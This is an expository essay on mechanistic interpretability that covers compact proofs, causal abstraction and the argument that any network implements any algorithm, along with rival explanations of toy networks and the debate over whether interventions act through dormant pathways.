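| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The full account of attention and copying | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of bounding sums | The same account | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The computation needed for a "cubic" proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. The networks' true accuracy is 99.92% whichever proof is used, so the gap between it and the guarantee measures what the proof fails to capture.

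A proof's length and the strength of its guarantee have to be judged together. Brute force gives the best possible guarantee but explains nothing. The shortest possible proof is an empty one, which guarantees nothing. The last two rows also show that a weak guarantee can come from clumsy mathematics rather than a bad explanation.

Gross and colleagues did find a link between faithfulness and the strength of a proof's guarantee. In their networks, the matrix that governs attention has one component about 620 times as large as the next, and some of the proofs ignore all the others. This simplification is closer to the truth in networks where the largest component is more dominant, and proofs of the same type and length usually gave better guarantees for those networks. The relationship was moderate, accounting for 41% of the variation even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

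Small errors were a bigger problem. The attention matrix is a product of four other matrices, and simplifying the product introduces only a small error. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. An explanation could therefore approximate every part of a network well without allowing anyone to prove much about the whole.

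The transformers that find the largest number have no ReLU layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, two members of the same team, Chun Hei Yip and Rajashree Agrawal, later sought similar bounds for a ReLU layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods in *Evaluating Explanations* and judged compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities that make an explanation good, including accuracy and simplicity.

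Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that disturbing only the discarded detail can't change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They expect to get it first in toy models and under restricted conditions. Physicists can often prove such bounds because the scales that matter for different forces are many orders of magnitude apart. In the discussion of *Dmitry’s Koan*, Vaintrob doubted that neural networks have such clean gaps between scales, and expected that degrading a network would leave many unwanted behaviours only partly switched off.

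## The objection that every network implements every algorithm

Each explanation tested so far could have failed its test. Even the pair-comparison algorithm fails if we match B1 with the wrong units. Whether an explanation passes depends on how we map the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify which maps are allowed. If we allow all of them, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers fits almost any network. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

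### Rocks, walls and programs

Putnam, whose octopus made multiple realizability famous, later turned against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object runs every program. His argument concerns finite-state automata, which consist of a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets it out for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

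1. An object implements an automaton over some period if we can map its physical states to the automaton's states so that each physical state causes one that the rule allows to come next.
2. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
3. The rock's seven one-minute stages therefore have no physical states in common.
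4. Suppose the automaton alternates between A and B. We map stages 1, 3, 5 and 7 to A, and stages 2, 4 and 6 to B.
5. The rock's state in each stage, given what its surroundings do to it, causes the next stage. The rock therefore goes through ABABABA, as the rule requires.

The same recipe works for any object and any automaton. If running the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds. John Searle made a similar argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), using the example of a wall that runs the word processor WordStar.

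Chalmers objects to step 1, which considers only what actually happens. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, it might have ended up in a state that the map doesn't cover. The automaton may also have rules for states that never came up, such as "if in C, go to D", and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam's map matches a single run of the automaton, but an implementation has to match the other possible runs too. Another possible objection is that A is an arbitrary collection of states rather than a real state of the rock. Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he sees no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones.

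Chalmers then shows that adding this requirement isn't enough. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the clock's successive states stand for the automaton's run from its usual starting state. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run from a state that the first run missed, and we add dial settings until every state of the automaton has a counterpart. Every rule now holds reliably, even for runs that never happen. But the clock still only goes through its fixed series of states, and whoever made the map had to work out all the runs in advance.

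His solution, in *On implementing a computation* (Chalmers, 1994), is to use automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. This condition is much stronger, and he concludes that it defeats Searle's criticism.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to runs that never happen and defends the weaker claim that over a finite period, every open system goes through the states of one particular run. This claim may matter in a debate about consciousness, if what an object experiences now can't depend on what it would have done otherwise. It matters less for explaining neural networks, because we want to know what a network would do with other inputs, and we test explanations by intervening.

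### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

Causal abstraction already includes the requirements Chalmers set. The algorithm's variables are separate components, each has its own place in the network, and interventions test what would happen under other conditions. But Sutter and colleagues prove that these requirements exclude very little when the maps are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues regard this theorem as an even stronger version of the argument about rocks and walls.

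The theorem applies to any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. If five assumptions hold, we can re-code each layer's states one to one so that the algorithm matches the network under every interchange intervention.

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list | There are enough real numbers to give every input its own codes | For text and digital images, but not for arbitrary real numbers |
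| No layer loses information about the input | The hidden state identifies the input | Almost certainly in untrained transformers, ignoring rounding; ReLU can break it |
| Some state of each layer leads to each possible output | Every prediction of the algorithm has a hidden state that produces it | Usually, in language models |
| The network has a unit for each variable, in the right order, and a spare unit in each layer | Every variable gets its own place | When the network is large compared with the algorithm |
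| The network solves the task | The answers are right when nobody intervenes | When researchers choose a network that does |

We can see how the proof works by rescuing an algorithm that failed earlier, the one that compares x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. It failed on a network that loses information about its input. Suppose another network gives the same sixteen answers but keeps all sixteen inputs distinct in a hidden layer of four units. We number the inputs from 0 to 15 by reading them as binary numbers, and build the map as follows:

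1. We give the hidden state for input number n the code (n, n, n, n). The first coordinate belongs to the variable "x1 = x3", the second belongs to "x2 = x4", and the others are spare. Any one coordinate identifies the input, so we can find the value of either variable by looking it up.
2. We take (0,0,0,0), which is number 0, as the base and (1,1,0,0), which is number 12, as the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (12, 0, 0, 0). No input has this code, so we are free to choose which hidden state it stands for.
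3. The algorithm predicts a no after this swap. We therefore let (12, 0, 0, 0) stand for some unused hidden state from which the network answers no.
4. We do the same for every other mixture of codes.

We won't run out of hidden states, because the activations are real numbers and any state that clearly leads to a no has infinitely many states close to it that do too. The finished map is one-to-one, and under it the intervention that refuted the algorithm now confirms it. The general proof repeats this layer by layer for algorithms with any number of variables.

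Like Putnam's premise that a rock is never in the same state twice, the assumption that no two inputs share a hidden state makes the states distinct, so we can label them however we like. For a network that meets the assumptions, passing the test with an unrestricted map therefore shows only that the algorithm gives the right answers, and explanatory faithfulness adds nothing to behavioural faithfulness.

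### Where the map does the work

The circuit with the variables D1 and D2, which Geiger and colleagues call M*, shows the problem on a smaller scale. D1 records whether the first pair is equal, and D2 is the final answer. The doubtful translation takes the value of B1 from D1 and sets B2 to 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal.

On the input (1,1,0,1), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so we correctly read B1 as 1 and B2 as 0. If we set B1 to 0 in the algorithm, B1 and B2 agree and the answer changes to yes. But if we set D1 to 0 in M*, D2 is still 0 and the answer is still no. This also makes D1 and D2 equal, so according to the map we have changed B2 as well.

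This is why the translation also requires us to rewire D2 to compare x3 with x4. Then D2 becomes 1, the answer is yes, and B2 keeps its value. But M* has no separate part that makes this comparison, and we supplied it ourselves when we rewired D2.

Requiring that M* really represent whether the first pair is equal may not exclude it. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation: the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. They argue that B1 meets all three in M*. But B1 is then no longer a set of states of the circuit, and we have to identify it with the operations that set it. This seems to me a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't a contradiction.

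### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

The map in the proof is a huge look-up table, and the theorem doesn't imply that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. To see what happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues ran distributed alignment search with more flexible maps than the rotation it normally looks for. Their non-linear maps are reversible neural networks, so each re-coding has an exact inverse. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on examples they hadn't used to train the map.

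Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network, with three hidden layers of sixteen units, to do the pair-comparison task on objects made of four numbers each. They tested the pair-comparison algorithm and one whose only variable is whether the first pair is equal. With linear maps, the IIA for both algorithms fell substantially in the third hidden layer, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. They even got an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights.

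They also tested an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, about chance, with every kind of map. A follow-up suggests that this result is consistent with the theorem, although it looks like a counterexample. Sutter and colleagues checked 1.28 million random inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the network seems to preserve its inputs. However, some of the hidden states are very close together. In the third layer, the nearest states from inputs with the same two equality values were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values.

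A non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with an IIA of over 99%, but its IIA never exceeded 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. The map described by the theorem probably exists but is too complicated for the reversible networks used in the experiment. The size of those networks was therefore already restricting the maps, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose.

Sutter and colleagues also tested four language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models come from Pythia, a family with public training checkpoints. Each test sentence names two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

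With non-linear maps, this algorithm had near-perfect IIA on the untrained models of all four sizes. The two smallest models fail the task even after full training, but non-linear maps still aligned them with the algorithm, less accurately than before training. Linear maps did much worse on untrained models. On the largest model, their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end.

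The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. The algorithm isn't strictly an abstraction of them either, since they give wrong answers without an intervention. They can still get a high IIA because it is measured only on runs with a swap. After a swap, the map sets the hidden state from which the model continues, and the map was trained to set one that leads to the predicted name. We should therefore check a network's ordinary answers before looking at its IIA. This check would have excluded the untrained models, but it can't rule out a false algorithm that gives the same answers as the network.

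### Allowing only linear maps

The strictest restriction is to allow no re-coding, so that each variable corresponds to its own group of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives a reason to want such groups: exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is. But the theorem's map already gives each variable its own coordinates, after scrambling everything else, so requiring separate groups is a constraint only if we also limit the re-coding. If we forbid re-coding completely, we reject the trained pair-comparison network, whose variables researchers could find only after a rotation.

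The usual compromise is to allow only linear maps, which excludes the contrived match with M*. Suppose D1 and D2 are ordinary numbers, and the output is yes when D2 is above some threshold. Under a linear map, D2 is the sum of one amount that depends on B1's coordinate and another that depends on B2's. D2 would have to be above the threshold when B1 and B2 are both 0 or both 1, and not when they differ. This is impossible, because the two values of D2 in the matching cases have the same total as the two values in the mismatched cases.

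Sutter and colleagues also tested linear maps on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are equal, where one particular pair has to be among them:

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6).

One way to compute this is to evaluate each bracket and then check whether either is true. Another is to check whether x3 = x4 and, separately, whether at least one of the other pairs is equal. Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to store the first algorithm's variables in the second layer, and others to store the second algorithm's variables there. With linear maps, the correct algorithm had perfect IIA in that layer and the wrong one had about 75% or 65%, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

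This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish algorithms that non-linear maps cannot. But it is a favourable case, because the training put each variable in its own group of units, where a linear map can find it. Networks not trained this way may store variables differently. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in a sequence as the size of the vector, so that no linear map can separate the two. In 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though perhaps that is partly because most researchers search with linear maps.

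A more recent objection is that linear maps are also too permissive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one unit to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The unit records whether the subject of the sentence is a man or a woman, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

Suppose the gender unit has the value −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and the value along the model's direction for grammatical number is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. We rotate the space by 45 degrees so that one new coordinate mixes gender and number equally, then replace that coordinate's value for "the man" with its value for "the woman". This adds 1 to both original values, so the number value rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The model therefore seems to use gender to choose the verb, although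 nothing in it reads the gender unit.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, because it joins a direction that only distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes outputs. In this example, the model's ordinary answers would reveal the mistake, because it still writes "is" after "the woman". Checking ordinary answers wouldn't reveal a parasite feature in an algorithm whose answers are all correct. They also found parasite features in real language models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

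Some researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, for example, uses linear maps that can't make any vector longer, so they can't amplify a faint signal. But rotations don't change lengths, so this limit alone would still allow the rotation in the gender example.

### Charging for complexity

We could instead allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation. Sutter and colleagues' results suggest that this complexity is informative. On the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached it only later. The model gets easier to align with the algorithm as it learns the task, as we would expect if the model starts to do computation that the map had to do earlier.

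It is hard to decide how much to penalize a map for its complexity. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models that they train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers proposed testing whether the probe could learn arbitrary labels equally well, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate never produced a solution, and they see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

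Penalizing complex maps would still settle easy cases. If one algorithm fits a network after a rotation and its rival needs a ten-layer map, it is reasonable to prefer the first. But a network might encode its real variables in a complicated way. Sutter and colleagues trained networks on the three-pair task without specifying an algorithm. As training went on, the linear maps' IIA for the two-bracket algorithm in the last two layers rose and then fell, while the non-linear maps' IIA stayed near perfect. The researchers hypothesize that the networks kept the algorithm but changed how they encoded its variables. If so, the penalty would wrongly count against the algorithm later in training.

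### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

A look-up table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues' main tests on Pythia used new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in the examples used to train the map. When they tested with new names, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It was still perfect on the fully trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. So even with a very flexible map, a test can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one if its inputs differ enough from the map's training examples.

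It is harder to say how different the test inputs have to be. New sentences weren't enough for Pythia, and new random objects weren't enough for the small network, which had an IIA of over 80% on them before any training. The test also detects only maps that have memorized their examples, not maps that have learned to do the task themselves. The theorem's map would pass, because in principle it covers every possible input.

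Geiger and colleagues want generalization for a somewhat different reason. Suppose a child can do the pair-comparison task when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. If our explanation is that the child compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, we would expect the child to cope with arrows in place of faces. That is reasonable only if the way the child tells arrows apart affects whatever state we have matched with B2. If our map has little to do with how the child processes anything, we have no reason to expect success with arrows.

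This suggests testing whether the explanation predicts what the network does by itself on new inputs, including its mistakes. Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on altered prompts, using linear maps. A map that supplies the right answers itself should do badly on such a test. For example, the algorithm aligned with the untrained Pythia models predicts correct names that the models don't produce.

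### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues also consider a favourable reading of the theorem. Its proof shows how to manipulate a network in terms that people understand, such as "treat the first pair as equal", while leaving the algorithm's other variables alone. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of explanation, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation. They find it hard to see what more we could demand of an explanation if we care about only one precisely defined behaviour.

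They point out that the manipulations may be too complicated for anyone to carry out, or even to work out. Even if we could carry them out, the control would be trivial. In the example with codes, the network answers no after the swap because we worked out that the algorithm would answer no, then chose a hidden state that produces this answer. We could get the same control by ignoring the hidden layers and overwriting the output. Sutter and colleagues' maps gave them nearly perfect control over which name the untrained Pythia models produced, even though those models had not learned anything for the algorithm to explain.

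## Rival explanations at the same level

Descriptions of the pair-comparison network's weights, features, circuit and algorithm can all be true together, because each explains something the others don't. Two different algorithms proposed for the same behaviour are rivals, because they explain the same thing. If one person claims that the network compares pairs and another claims that it counts ones, describing it at another level won't reconcile the two claims. An intervention settled that case, but sometimes both explanations pass the test.

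Restricting the maps doesn't prevent rival explanations. Sutter and colleagues' theorem requires maps of unlimited complexity, but rivals also exist when each variable has to correspond to a few units, with no re-coding.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They call explanations identifiable under a standard of evidence if exactly one explanation meets that standard. They call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network, but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. A list of weights and an algorithm are therefore not incompatible, because they simplify the network in different ways.

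To look for incompatible explanations, they trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units, so it is small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation of it. They ran this check in two ways, each corresponding to a common strategy in interpretability.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Each possible circuit was run as a network of its own, and 85 gave every answer correctly. An interpretation of one of these circuits treats every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the gates' values always fit the activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

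The second strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. One study tried to match the variables of two candidate algorithms for XOR with every group of units, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. Both algorithms fitted the network, with 159 such matches in total.

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another network of the same design, which helps explain these numbers. One hidden unit has its highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when a single input is 1, and its lowest when both are 1. If we draw the line between "off" and "on" at about 0, the unit is on unless both inputs are 1. If we draw it at about 0.3, the unit is on only when both inputs are 0. A second unit behaves in the same way. In half of the readings, the first unit is on unless both inputs are 1, and the second is on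 only when both are 0. The other half swap the two units. The readings conflict because every variable had to have exactly two values. A variable with three values, for the number of ones in the input, would describe both units.

Some of the rival algorithms are also the same algorithm written differently. In that network, four of the 56 logical formulas for XOR had perfect placements. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These differ only in which value of each variable we call true, and the other two formulas differ from each other in the same way. The location is still partly ambiguous, because either of two units can serve as "at least one input is 1".

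The number of perfect circuits depends heavily on the standard they must meet. Behavioural faithfulness, applied to part of a network, requires only correct answers. In the pair-comparison network, units 3 and 4 of the second hidden layer are optional when the inputs are zeros and ones. For each unit, we can keep both incoming arrows, keep only the first, keep only the second, or drop the unit. These four options for each unit give sixteen circuits with perfect answers, although the network itself uses every arrow.

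Explanations that place the same variable in different locations needn't conflict either. If one explanation places the distance a in one hidden layer of the pair-comparison network and another places it in the other, they can both be true, but Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible. The 45,000 readings therefore don't all contradict one another, though the experiment does show that far more than one explanation meets the usual criteria.

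### Larger networks and more tasks

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations, though one might expect fewer if a larger network ends up using only a small part of itself. They trained networks on simple logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

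The number of explanations fell as a network was trained on more logic gates at once, up to four, with no clear change beyond that. This is encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks and presumably have less capacity to spare for each. But they are also far wider, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. More careful training, with noise added to the inputs, didn't help much. The average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

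They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, and then three hidden layers of three units each. They couldn't search all of it, so they searched the part from the first three-unit layer to the output and found 3,209 perfect circuits. Any circuit that works for the earlier layers can continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 perfect circuits if it has any.

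This is weaker evidence about large networks than it seems, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network. XOR is also an unusually easy test for a false algorithm to pass, because its four possible inputs give only sixteen combinations of a base and a source on which the algorithm could fail. An explanation of a language model has to hold for many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why it would. That seems fair, although we can't tell from their counts how common the problem is in practice.

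### Matrices, cosets and group multiplication

Rival explanations also arise when researchers study the same kind of network and reach different conclusions. The best example is networks trained to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one after another is always equivalent to one of the 120. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication, and the rearrangements with this operation form a group called S5. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output their product. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies ReLU to the sum. The result raises or lowers the score of each possible answer.

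Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained such networks with representation theory in *A Toy Model of Universality*. One can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the product of the two rearrangements. In modular addition, these matrices are rotations. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and multiplies them in its hidden layer. It then scores each candidate z by undoing z after the product and measuring how close the result is to no rearrangement. The score is highest when z is the correct answer. They found the matrices for x and y in the embeddings and the product's matrix in the hidden activations.

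Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed a different algorithm. They noticed that almost every hidden unit takes only a few distinct values, which correspond to the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, and its cosets are the equal-sized blocks that it divides the larger group into. For example, the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup of S5 with five cosets, one for each place object 1 can go.

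On this account, a unit might check whether the product sends object 1 to place 4. Suppose y is applied first. One of the unit's two numbers depends on where y sends object 1, and the other depends on which place x sends to place 4. If these are the same place, the numbers cancel and the unit stays off. If the unit is on, the product doesn't send object 1 to place 4, so the unit raises the score of every answer that also doesn't. With enough such units, the correct answer gets the highest score.

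These accounts make different predictions about the weights. If the matrix account is right, the weights of each unit should be a mixture of entries from a single irreducible representation, which is a set of matrices that can't be split into smaller ones. If the coset account is right, the weights should be constant within cosets. Neither property implies the other. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and found that every network they examined has both properties.

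Both teams had therefore described the weights correctly, but neither had fully explained how the units work together. The matrix account does not explain how the network carries out the multiplication step. The coset account does not specify which numbers the units should use, although a bad choice would make them cancel when they shouldn't.

Wilson Wu and colleagues filled this gap with sets of vectors that each matrix only rearranges. The standard four-dimensional representation of S5 has such a set, made up of five vectors spaced evenly on a sphere. A complete circuit has one unit for each ordered pair of these vectors, 25 in total. The units' contributions add up to a score for z that depends only on how z differs from the correct answer.

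Any weights with both of the earlier properties fit this pattern, so the new account covers what both teams had seen. It also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had been puzzling on the matrix account. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so its circuit needs 100 units.

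Wilson Wu and colleagues compared the coset account with their own by turning each into compact proofs of the networks' minimum accuracy. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum of 0% for every network. The new account gave an average of 50.4%, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Its guaranteed minimum was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The researchers found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the new account, for example because units for some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guaranteed minimum for the other 55 was 91.7%.

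A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset account, because the proof may have been poorly constructed. But the evidence for the account was weaker than it had seemed. Stander and colleagues had intervened on their networks and got results that agreed with the account. When Wilson Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network to which the account couldn't apply, the results still agreed with it.

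Both observations held up, but neither of the original algorithms was a complete explanation. The two theories were mostly incomplete descriptions of the same units rather than true alternatives. The third algorithm is well supported for about half of the networks.

### The argument over dormant pathways

A better explanation doesn't always incorporate its rivals. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that an intervention can produce exactly the predicted answer through a route the network never normally uses. Its example is a network that copies its input, x. The network has three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and its output is 2h2 + h3. The output doesn't depend on h1, and h2 is always 0, so it seems obvious that h3 carries the input to the output.

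Now take 1 as the base and 5 as the source. The hidden states are (1,0,1) and (5,0,5). If we swap only h3, we get (1,0,5) and the output is 5, as expected. Suppose we instead swap the component along the direction (1,1,0), which mixes h1 and h2 equally. The source is larger by 4 on h1 and equal on h2, so the swap adds 2 to both units and gives (3,2,1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The difference between the inputs comes from h1, which has no effect on the output, and the effect comes from h2, which never varies. (The gender unit in the earlier example of a parasite feature plays the same role as h1.)

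Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 on sentences that name two people and break off just before the name of the one who receives something. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to matter little for this task. They call this direction an illusion. Swapping along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, but only 13.5% after they took out the part of the direction that can't affect the output. Swapping the whole layer increased the preference by 8%.

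Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom helped develop DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same test to h3, the supposedly genuine direction in the copying network. When they remove the part of h3 that can't affect the output, the swap keeps only 20% of its effect, giving 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that the test rejects good explanations.

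This calculation is less damaging than it looks. What remains of h3 is a short vector, and the calculation doesn't rescale it to length 1, although swapping along a direction normally requires this. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h3 passes the test. But the direction (1,1,0) then passes too, because the network has one output and only one direction can affect it. Without rescaling, (1,1,0) keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the copying network, although it may still be informative in GPT-2, where many directions can affect the layer's output.

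A stronger point in the reply is that the copying network has more than one correct description. If we rotate the coordinates of h1 and h2 by 45 degrees, the three coordinates contribute x, −x and x to the output. One explanation is that h3 carries the input and the other two contributions cancel. Another is that the first rotated coordinate carries the input and the second cancels h3. Under either explanation, removing the two parts that supposedly cancel leaves the output unchanged. The explanations have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, so they are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition, and no intervention on one coordinate at a time can distinguish them. We can choose between them only by giving the original units a special status.

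Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the copying network and that a "true" explanation is hard to define. For real models, they assume that attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful parts. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the layer has learned. They expect to find one in any MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate, and it would be surprising if all of those layers contributed to the task.

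Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues doubt that the GPT-2 direction matters much, since swapping along it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. But they would regard well-supported examples as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They judge an explanation by how well it predicts what the network does when we intervene, whereas Makelov and colleagues want to know which parts produce the answer when nobody intervenes. An explanation based on a dormant pathway can therefore meet Wu and colleagues' standard without meeting Makelov and colleagues'. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), similarly argues that when an intervention pushes a network into an unnatural state, whether this is harmful depends on what the researcher claims to have learned from it.

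Measurement can partly answer the question about ordinary behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of swapping along a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state. In the copying network, swaps along (1,1,0), along the direction at right angles to it in the same plane, and along h3 change the output by 4, −4 and 4 respectively. These changes sum to 4, which is the effect of swapping the whole state. They prove that such effects always add up in this way to a first approximation, so the effect of one part can exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest has an effect in the opposite direction.

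DAS tends to find directions with this property because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction in the last state before the output changed the model's judgement of a film review three times as much as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that this comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces, but doesn't settle whether the rest is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues can't treat an excess as proof of an illusion either, because the direction they validated as genuine in GPT-2 removed 140.7% of the model's preference, more than the 123.6% removed by swapping the whole state there.

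In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how readily DAS uses them. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of successful DAS interventions worked mainly through the planted pathways when those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept DAS away from the direction that the model really uses. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that DAS usually succeeds in these smaller models without relying on pathways that push units outside their normal range. They don't rule out pathways that keep every unit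 within its normal range, because Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable for those.

### Ways to choose between rivals

The simplest remedy is to prefer the sparsest explanation, the one with the fewest parts. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems arbitrary to dismiss a completely different explanation for having one extra unit. In their experiments, sparsity didn't single out one explanation. The sparsest explanation can also be wrong. Of the sixteen perfect circuits in the pair-comparison network, the sparsest leaves out units 3 and 4, so it gives the wrong answer on inputs such as (0,1,0,2).

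Stricter causal tests look more promising. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a causal justification for any part left out. In the pair-comparison network, if the base input is (1,0,0,0) and unit 4 is given the value it has on (1,0,1,0), the answer changes from no to yes, so a circuit without unit 4 leaves out a part that affects the answer. Taken literally, though, the requirement would also count against the pair-comparison algorithm, which has no variable for unit 4, and an explanation that did account for every state would be no simpler than the network.

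Another way to make the test stricter is to keep interventions close to the states that ordinary inputs produce. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for this purpose. Liu and Chen report that on GPT-2, a similar penalty on later layers reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not remove the false successes when they kept DAS away from the real direction. Staying close to ordinary states also would not settle the case of the copying network, where every ordinary state has the form (x,0,x). Swapping h3 gives (1,0,5) and swapping along (1,1,0) gives (3,2,1), and no input produces either state.

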